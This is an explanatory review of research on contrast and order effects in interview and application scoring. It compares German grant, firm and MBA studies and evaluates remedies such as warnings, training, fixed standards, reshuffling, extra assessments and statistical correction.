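Simonsohn and Gino found two patterns in their MBA interviews that seem to contradict the German results. Earlier scores for specific qualities, such as communication, had no significant effect on later ones. The influence of earlier scores also grew through the day, whereas in Germany the previous candidate's influence declined over the sequence.

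Differences in precision partly explain why the studies conflict on specific scores. The German firm's evaluators combined several ratings into scores for two broad skills, and the researchers had independent ratings of the previous candidate on each. The MBA study had five separate scores, all from the same interviewer. If an interviewer was generous one day, all of that day's scores would rise together, which could hide some contrast. Even the result for the average of the five scores did not rule out substantial contrast.

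The communication score is harder to explain away. It fell by only 0.009 points for each extra point in the earlier average, with a margin of error of about 0.06. A contrast effect as strong as the one in an average grant interview, where the link between successive votes was also about 0.06, would just fit within that margin, but one as strong as the firm's 0.13 would not.

The second conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. The German study measured the influence of the immediate predecessor, while the MBA study measured the effect of a one-point increase in the average of all earlier scores that day. In the recall model, the weights always add up to one, so if every earlier candidate is one point better, the norm rises by one point whether there have been two candidates or ten. With *s* fixed, the influence of the average should therefore stay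 constant even as the influence of the immediate predecessor falls.

The German firm's data fit this. In the second interview of the day, a yes for the only earlier candidate lowered the chance of a yes by about 15 percentage points. In the third, two earlier yeses lowered it by about the same amount compared with two noes. When measured as in the MBA study, the effect at the firm was roughly constant.

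Balancing predicts the growth in the MBA interviews, because a surplus of high scores builds up over the day. Recall does not predict it. The gambler's fallacy would also predict it if interviewers imagined one urn for the whole day. Simonsohn and Gino wrote that a lack of growth would have counted against narrow bracketing, but that finding growth would not rule out contrast, since earlier research on contrast made no clear prediction about growth.

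The second interview of the day allows a direct comparison between the studies, because the average of the earlier scores is just the previous applicant's score. The drop was 0.03 in the MBA study, about 0.10 in the second and third grant interviews, and 0.15 at the firm. Judging by the number of interviews, the MBA estimate has a margin of error of around 0.08, so it is compatible with the grant result but not with the firm's.

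Experience could explain the weak start. The MBA interviewers each conducted about 300 interviews in the data, compared with about 24 for the firm's evaluators and 17 for the grant's. Experience made no clear difference in Germany, but hardly anyone there had enough to show the effect of several hundred interviews. Interviewers with a very steady standard might show little contrast but still feel uneasy about giving too many high scores in a day. The length of the day cannot be the reason, because the MBA interviewers averaged 4.5 interviews a day, much closer to the firm's three than to the grant's twelve.

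The timing of the scores may also matter. Grant evaluators settle their scores at the end, so they can spread any balancing over the whole batch. Interviewers who must commit to a score after each conversation can balance only by changing later scores, so the pressure to balance would build up. The MBA article does not report when interviewers entered their scores. The firm's evaluators could enter theirs after each interview, so they should have felt the same pressure.

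There may be some balancing at the firm too. In the third interview, the candidate two places back had about half the influence of the immediate predecessor, whereas the recall weights of 18% and 82% imply less than a quarter. The margin of error is wide enough that those weights could still be right. It is unclear why the effect was so much stronger in the firm's second interview than in the MBA study's. Nobody has been able to check the MBA scores against the school's records, so the difference may not need a psychological explanation.

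### Can it be reasonable to score lower after strong applicants?

An evaluator could defend lowering Vera's score after several strong applicants with an argument that has three premises:

1. Evaluators are not sure what standard to apply, because they don't know how good this year's applicants are.
2. The other applicants provide information about this.
3. Places are limited, so an applicant's merit depends partly on how good the others are.

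If all three are true, a run of strong applicants is a reason to raise the standard, and an applicant who deserved a 6 under the old standard deserves a lower score under the new one.

The argument works best for a new evaluator. Suppose she thinks this year's average applicant is probably about a 6, but could easily be a 5 or a 7 (a standard deviation of 1), and individual applicants vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2. If the first applicant is an 8, she should move her estimate of the average a fifth of the way towards it, 1²/(1² + 2²), to 6.4. After *k* applicants, she should move it *k*/(*k* + 4) of the way from 6 to their average, so four applicants who average 8 should bring her to 7. If she scores people relative to the pool, she can reasonably give Vera a lower score after those four than if Vera had come first.

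An experienced evaluator has much less to learn. If she already knew the pool's average to within a quarter of a point, one applicant with an 8 should move her estimate by only 0.03. If learning explained the effect, experience should weaken it, but in the German data it did not.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also tested whether evaluators reacted more to clearer information, as good learners should. They compared cases where the other two evaluators agreed about the previous grant candidate with cases where those two disagreed. In both, a yes for the previous candidate lowered the next one's chance by about 5 points. This test is rather weak, because the effect could be about 40% smaller after an unclear candidate and still be within the margin of error, and disagreement between two other people doesn't mean that this evaluator was unsure.

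Learning explains the fading of the effect over the sequence better than it explains the other patterns. In the example, the latest applicant moves the estimate by a fifth of their distance from it in the second interview, but by only a fifteenth in the twelfth. This two-thirds fall is close to the fall in the grant interviews.

But the second premise gives every earlier applicant equal weight, since the latest applicant in a random order is no more informative about the pool than the one before. After applicants who deserve a 5, a 5 and an 8, in any order, the average is 6, so the beginner should not change her estimate. Under the contrast model, however, Vera got 5.84 when the 8 came last and 6.08 when it came first.

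Recent applicants would deserve more weight if the pool were changing. For instance, if an employer interviews people as they apply, the best might apply early, and last week's candidates would then be a better guide than last month's. But the grant candidates all belonged to one batch, and a timetable decided their order.

Poor memory is a more promising explanation. An evaluator who can recall only the last candidate has to learn from that candidate alone. She should still move her estimate by only a fifth of the distance, and she could do better by consulting her notes. Radbruch and Schiprowski point out that this explanation would also need a separate standard for each group of candidates to account for why resemblance matters. It would also have to explain how evaluators who remembered only the last candidate could take the whole batch into account when they revised their scores.

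The third premise also gives no reason for a neighbouring applicant to matter more than any other. When places are limited, a strong rival reduces Vera's chances by the same amount whether the two interviews were ten minutes or a day apart. The premise hardly applies to the grant programme anyway, because the programme did not limit the number of places at a workshop.

An evaluator might also alternate between yes and no because she worries about how a run of yeses would look to her superiors. Chen and colleagues consider this possible for judges and umpires but not for the loan officers, because the researchers did not report the order of the officers' decisions to anyone outside the experiment. The officers still showed reversals when they received flat pay.

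The argument from learning and limited places can justify at most the influence that every member of a batch has on an applicant's score. In the grant interviews, the immediate predecessor had about three times the influence of an average member, so the argument leaves about two-thirds of the predecessor's effect unjustified.

The defence is weaker still because the grant evaluators could revise their scores. On Saturday morning, an evaluator may have had to guess the standard from one or two candidates. By the time she finalised her scores, she had met all twelve, and what she had learned about the pool applied equally to each of them. It gave her no reason to score Vera lower than an equally good candidate who followed someone weak.

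## What reduces the effect of order

Suppose three people read the applications in the same order, and Vera's file comes straight after an outstanding one. Training the readers to disregard the outstanding file would make each of Vera's three scores more accurate. The employer could instead shuffle the pile separately for each reader. Vera would then be unlikely to follow the outstanding applicant more than once, and the errors in her three scores would partly cancel out. The readers would still be as easily influenced as before, so shuffling only spreads the errors more evenly among applicants. Researchers have tested some remedies on real evaluators and only simulated others.

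### Warnings and practice

The German grant programme tried the easiest remedy, which was to warn evaluators about the effect. The organiser briefs evaluators when they arrive at a workshop on Friday evening. From January 2023, the organisers' notes for this briefing explained the contrast effect and gave figures from the programme's own past interviews. The notes advised evaluators to concentrate on the selection criteria, to review the candidates in a different order when settling the final scores, and to recall the circumstances of each interview.

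The season runs from October to March, so Radbruch and Schiprowski could compare 6,136 interviews from before and after the new briefing. Before it, a yes for the previous candidate lowered the next one's chance of a yes by 5.9 percentage points. Afterwards, it lowered it by 7.6 points. They then used four earlier seasons to adjust for the usual difference between autumn and winter, and found that the effect was 0.9 points larger than expected without the briefing.

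The two economists conclude that the briefing did not halve the effect. The votes alone can't establish this, because the margin of error around the 0.9 points is almost 6 points either way, so a large benefit is still possible. Their regression on the previous candidate's quality is better evidence, because the largest reduction within its margin of error is about 44%.

The programme asked organisers to follow the notes closely, but evaluators who heard the advice on Friday may have forgotten it by Sunday afternoon. Even those who remembered it would have found it hard to apply. If Vera seemed mediocre after a brilliant candidate, she may in fact have been mediocre, and an evaluator given only a general warning wouldn't know whether to raise her score or by how much.

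*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, by Latham, Wexley and Pursell, describes a 1973 laboratory experiment in which Wexley, Sanders and Yukl tried to reduce contrast effects in psychology students' ratings of applicants. Warning the students did not work, and neither did telling them to compare each applicant with a preset standard. Their ratings changed only after an intensive workshop in which they practised on videotaped applicants and learned immediately how accurate they had been.

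In a study reported in 1975, Latham and colleagues randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a similar workshop lasting nine hours, a six-hour group discussion or no training. The workshop and the discussion both covered contrast and three other rating errors. In the workshop's contrast exercise, managers rated two highly qualified applicants for an accountant's job and then an average one. They discussed how the first two could affect their rating of the third, and practised rating against a fixed standard.

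Six months later, half of each group rated an average applicant after a highly qualified one, and the other half rated the same applicant after a poorly qualified one. The table gives the average applicant's mean rating on a nine-point scale.

| Training | After a strong applicant | After a weak applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Group discussion | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
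| Workshop | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

This is the most promising result for any remedy that acts on a single score, but each figure in the middle columns comes from only ten managers. The workshop almost certainly helped, because chance would rarely produce such a large gap between the workshop managers and the untrained ones. But the workshop's figure of 0.1 has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so up to half of the contrast effect might have remained. It is just plausible that the group discussion's advantage over no training was due to chance.

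The managers were also tested on the same kind of extreme sequence they had practised on, although in interviews afterwards they did not seem to know which error each tape was meant to test. The researchers did not test them in real interviews. Among the German grant evaluators, a two-day interviewing course made no clear difference, so even long training may not help. A nine-hour workshop would also take longer than the seven hours a grant evaluator spends interviewing in a weekend.

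### Fixed standards

An anchored scale describes what an applicant must do to earn each score, so evaluators can compare the applicant with a description instead of with the last person they saw. The airline Mills studied had such a scale. Assessors asked all candidates the same questions, then worked in pairs to agree on a score from −1 to 5 for each of six competencies, where a 2 meant the minimum acceptable answer. Candidates were still somewhat less likely to get a job offer when the previous candidate had scored higher (a correlation of −0.15).

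Some of this link may have had other causes. Mills mentions an unspoken expectation that assessors would hire a certain number of people each week, which could have led them to balance their decisions. The airline used only one type of interview, so its records can't show how large the effect would have been without the scale.

The students in the 1973 experiment also showed contrast despite having a preset standard. An evaluator who knows that a 2 requires an acceptable answer must still decide whether Vera's answer was acceptable, and the previous applicant can influence that decision. Model answers leave less for the evaluator to decide, which may be why scores on the preset questions in Seoul showed no contrast.

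Some rules meant to make scoring fairer could make order effects worse. Three of the seven admissions reviewers whom Liu and colleagues interviewed described instructions to aim for a suggested average score. Such a target makes generous and strict reviewers more alike, but it also forces a reviewer with an unusually strong batch to mark everyone in it down. If batches are random, the average quality of a batch typically differs from the pool's average by about 0.16 standard deviations for 40 applicants and 0.41 for six. A target therefore does little harm over a large pile of files, but over one day's interviews it would make reviewers offset high scores with low ones, which organisations should be trying to prevent.

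Another common recommendation is to score everyone's answers to one question before moving on to the next, so that reviewers need to remember only one standard at a time. Reviewers in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment used this method with a scoring guide, but order still affected their scores. The experiment had no comparison group that read whole applications, so it can't show whether the method weakened the effect.

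Shuffling the answers again for each question has a more certain benefit. Without reshuffling, Vera's four answers could all follow those of the same strong applicant, putting her at a disadvantage on every question. If each follows a different applicant's answer, the average quality of her neighbours varies half as much (1/√4), assuming that people who answer one question well answer them all well.

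### Changing who follows whom

In the grant interviews, the previous candidate had the most influence when they were more similar to the current candidate than the one two places back was. Radbruch and Schiprowski therefore simulated an order that avoids such cases. Their algorithm starts with a random candidate and keeps adding whoever has the lowest relative similarity to the one before. This weakened the link between successive votes by about 40% when the algorithm used four characteristics, including gender and migration background, and by about 20% when it used gender alone.

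These figures hold only if evaluators would react to each kind of pair as they did in the original timetable. They also account only for the applicant immediately before. If physicists and medical students alternate, a physicist follows a medical student, but the evaluator may instead compare her with the previous physicist, only two places back.

In the two economists' recall model, any weight the previous candidate loses moves to earlier candidates. When an evaluator scores the fourth candidate, the third has about 75% of the weight in the evaluator's standard if the second and third are equally similar to the fourth. That share falls to 47% if the second is more similar. If the second candidate has all the remaining weight, the spread of the evaluator's standard falls from √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.79 standard deviations of candidate quality to √(0.47² + 0.53²) = 0.71. The fourth candidate's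 score would then depend only about 10% less on whom the evaluator had seen, even though the previous candidate's influence had fallen by more than a third.

The make-up of the batch also limits how far an organisation can separate similar applicants. With nine medical students and three physicists, most of the medical students have to follow another medical student. The organisation may also find it hard to explain to applicants why it schedules them by gender or migration background.

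Longer breaks between interviews may have weakened the effect of order in the grant interviews, but they add hours to the schedule. Six 35-minute interviews with an hour between them take eight and a half hours, not counting the group discussions that grant evaluators also have to watch.

What evaluators do between interviews may also matter. At the airline, assessors used the short gap to discuss the candidate who had just left, so that person was fresh in their minds when the next one came in. Mills recommends giving assessors a real break and rotating the teams.

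For written applications, giving each reader a separate random order takes almost no effort. With three readers, the average quality of Vera's three predecessors varies about 58% as much as the quality of a single predecessor (1/√3), and nobody is likely to come first in every pile. Interviewers can get the same benefit if candidates visit their rooms in different orders. When there is only one order, as in a skating competition, randomising it gives everyone the same chance beforehand. But the organisers still have to commit to one draw, as Wang and Pananjady point out, and whoever draws a bad place gets no compensation.

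### More assessments

Extra assessments reduce the effect of order by averaging the error over more scores, although the error in each score stays the same. In both German organisations, a candidate has three assessments and can follow another candidate in two of them. If the predecessors are independent draws from the same pool, the standard deviation of their average quality is proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of predecessors. Going from three assessments with two predecessors to ten with nine multiplies that standard deviation by √(2/9), or about 0.47. This is roughly why Radbruch and Schiprowski find in a simulation that an organisation would need about ten assessments per candidate to halve the effect on the final decision.

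They assume in their simulation that a given average quality of predecessors shifts the final decision by the same amount, however many assessments there are. But one of the three original assessments has no predecessor, and its share of the total falls as the organisation adds more assessments. If the decision depends on a simple average of all the scores, the error in that average is proportional to √*m*/(*m* + 1), which falls more slowly than the error in their simulation.

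| Assessments per candidate, all but one with a predecessor | Effect left under the simulation's assumption | Error left in a simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 71% | 85% |
| 10 | 47% | 64% |
| 17 | 35% | 50% |

Reducing the effect of order by adding assessments requires many more evaluators. If each of the 48 candidates at a grant workshop had nine interviews instead of two, the programme would need 36 evaluators instead of eight. A fourth or fifth assessment may still be worthwhile, because it also averages out evaluators' other random errors.

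Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest concentrating the extra effort on doubtful cases. A computer system could flag a score when the previous candidate was unusually strong or weak and a small change in the score would alter the outcome. Suppose Vera has an 8 and two 7s, and one of the 7s came right after a brilliant candidate. One more point on that score would give her 23 points and two yeses, enough for the grant, so the committee would discuss her case or arrange another interview. The system should also flag candidates who only just passed after following someone weak, because otherwise the committee would correct only the scores that were too low.

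The grant committee already discusses borderline candidates and typically changes two or three of about 150 votes per workshop. But it hears the scores for one candidate at a time, in quick succession, so members can't easily work out whom an evaluator had seen before each one. Flags would give them that information.

The two economists have not tested this proposal, and most flags would probably be false alarms. They estimate that only about 2% to 5% of grant votes would have gone the other way without the link between successive decisions. At a workshop with 96 interview votes, that would be roughly three votes. A stricter flagging rule would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of those three.

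### Second passes and direct comparisons

Evaluators could instead review all their scores from memory after seeing everyone, but this seems to help little. The grant evaluators already review their scores this way, and the previous candidate still affects their final scores. The briefing that made no detectable difference also included advice to change the order for this review.

A reader can score written files a second time in a new order. If the two readings were independent, averaging their scores would reduce the error from neighbours to about 71% of its original size. But readers will remember some of their first scores, so the benefit should be smaller.

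Wang and Pananjady add that revision lets judges who favour one contestant cheat by going back and lowering the rivals' scores. Waiting until the end to give any scores would prevent this, but it puts more strain on the judges' memory.

Side-by-side review lets an evaluator compare Vera with applicants chosen for a good reason, such as having the same score, instead of with whoever came before her. Wang and Pananjady cite research that found rankings and paired comparisons more effective than scores in some areas, including grading. But comparing every pair takes 66 comparisons for twelve applicants and 7,140 for 120, so the method is most practical for applicants near the cut-off. It also requires files or recordings that evaluators can look at again.

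### Statistical correction

Wang and Pananjady also propose correcting the scores afterwards. Their method is designed for evaluators who score each applicant by rank among those seen so far. For the applicant reviewed in place *t*, it finds the rank *r*, counted from the bottom, for which *r*/(*t* + 1) is closest to the score, then inserts the applicant at that rank in a running list. In the earlier example, Vera was reviewed fifth and scored 0.33, while the weakest applicant was reviewed first and scored 0.50. Since 2/(5 + 1) = 0.33, the method places Vera second from the bottom, which is her true rank.

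If evaluators follow the rule exactly, the corrected ranking is always right. If their scores also contain random errors and the applicants come in random order, the average mistake in rank grows at most in proportion to the size of those errors. The two researchers prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

However, real evaluators have usually seen other applicants before. A second version of the method treats this experience as *n*₀ extra applicants at the start of the sequence and replaces *t* + 1 with *n*₀ + *t* + 1. The more experience it assumes, the less it changes the original ranking. Somebody has to choose *n*₀, and in the tests this choice often determined whether the correction helped.

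The tests used the online workers who judged the sizes of circles. When the circles appeared in every possible order, the workers' uncorrected scores already ranked the circles well, and the correction made the rankings worse, especially when *n*₀ was small.

The correction did better in two experiments where the researchers had chosen the orders to reveal bias. In one, all the workers ended with the same five large circles. Those who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 9.0 out of 10, while those who had started with the large ones gave them 6.8 the second time. The corrected rankings were more accurate than the original ones when *n*₀ was 5 or 10, but the correction was too large when *n*₀ was zero.

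Interviewing people in random order is closer to the experiment in which the correction did harm. The method is also not designed to remove the extra influence of the applicant reviewed just before. For hiring, Wang and Pananjady suggest using disagreements between the original and corrected rankings to decide which applicants to look at again. They do not recommend replacing the original ranking with the corrected one.

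### Showing reviewers their own inconsistencies

Liu and colleagues built BiasEye, a screening interface that helps reviewers find scores that don't fit their usual standard. Charts next to each file show how the applicant compares with the rest of the pool on twelve measures, such as grades, awards and publications. On a summary page, the reviewer chooses some of the files they have already scored, and a machine-learning model uses them to estimate how much weight the reviewer gives each measure. The model then predicts a score for every applicant, and colours mark the files where the prediction and the reviewer's score differ.

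This could help with contrast because the previous applicant raises some scores and lowers others. A model based on many files largely averages these errors out, so the applicant before Vera hardly affects its prediction for her. A steady change in standards would not average out this way. Perhaps for this reason, 13 of 19 participants in the test left their first five to ten files out of the model's training, believing they had been stricter or more lenient then.

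Twenty students each scored 40 real applications to a master's programme, and Liu and colleagues analysed 18 students' results. Half of the students had the charts from the start. They changed more scores than the others in the first round, and fewer in the second, when everyone could use the model. They also felt that their criteria were more consistent.

These results do not show that the students' scores became more accurate, because the researchers had no reliable measure of the applicants' quality. The researchers also did not test whether a strong file lowered the score of the next one. Students with the charts agreed more on the best applicants' scores, but this may have been because they were all looking at the same twelve measures. The students were also encouraged to aim for an average of 3, which could itself have led them to balance their scores.

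The model can also introduce new errors, because it relies mainly on information that can be counted or ranked. One participant kept a higher score than the model predicted because the applicant had been in an experimental class, where a low rank was understandable. Another had given an applicant a 1, saw a prediction of about 5 and raised the score without understanding why the prediction was higher.
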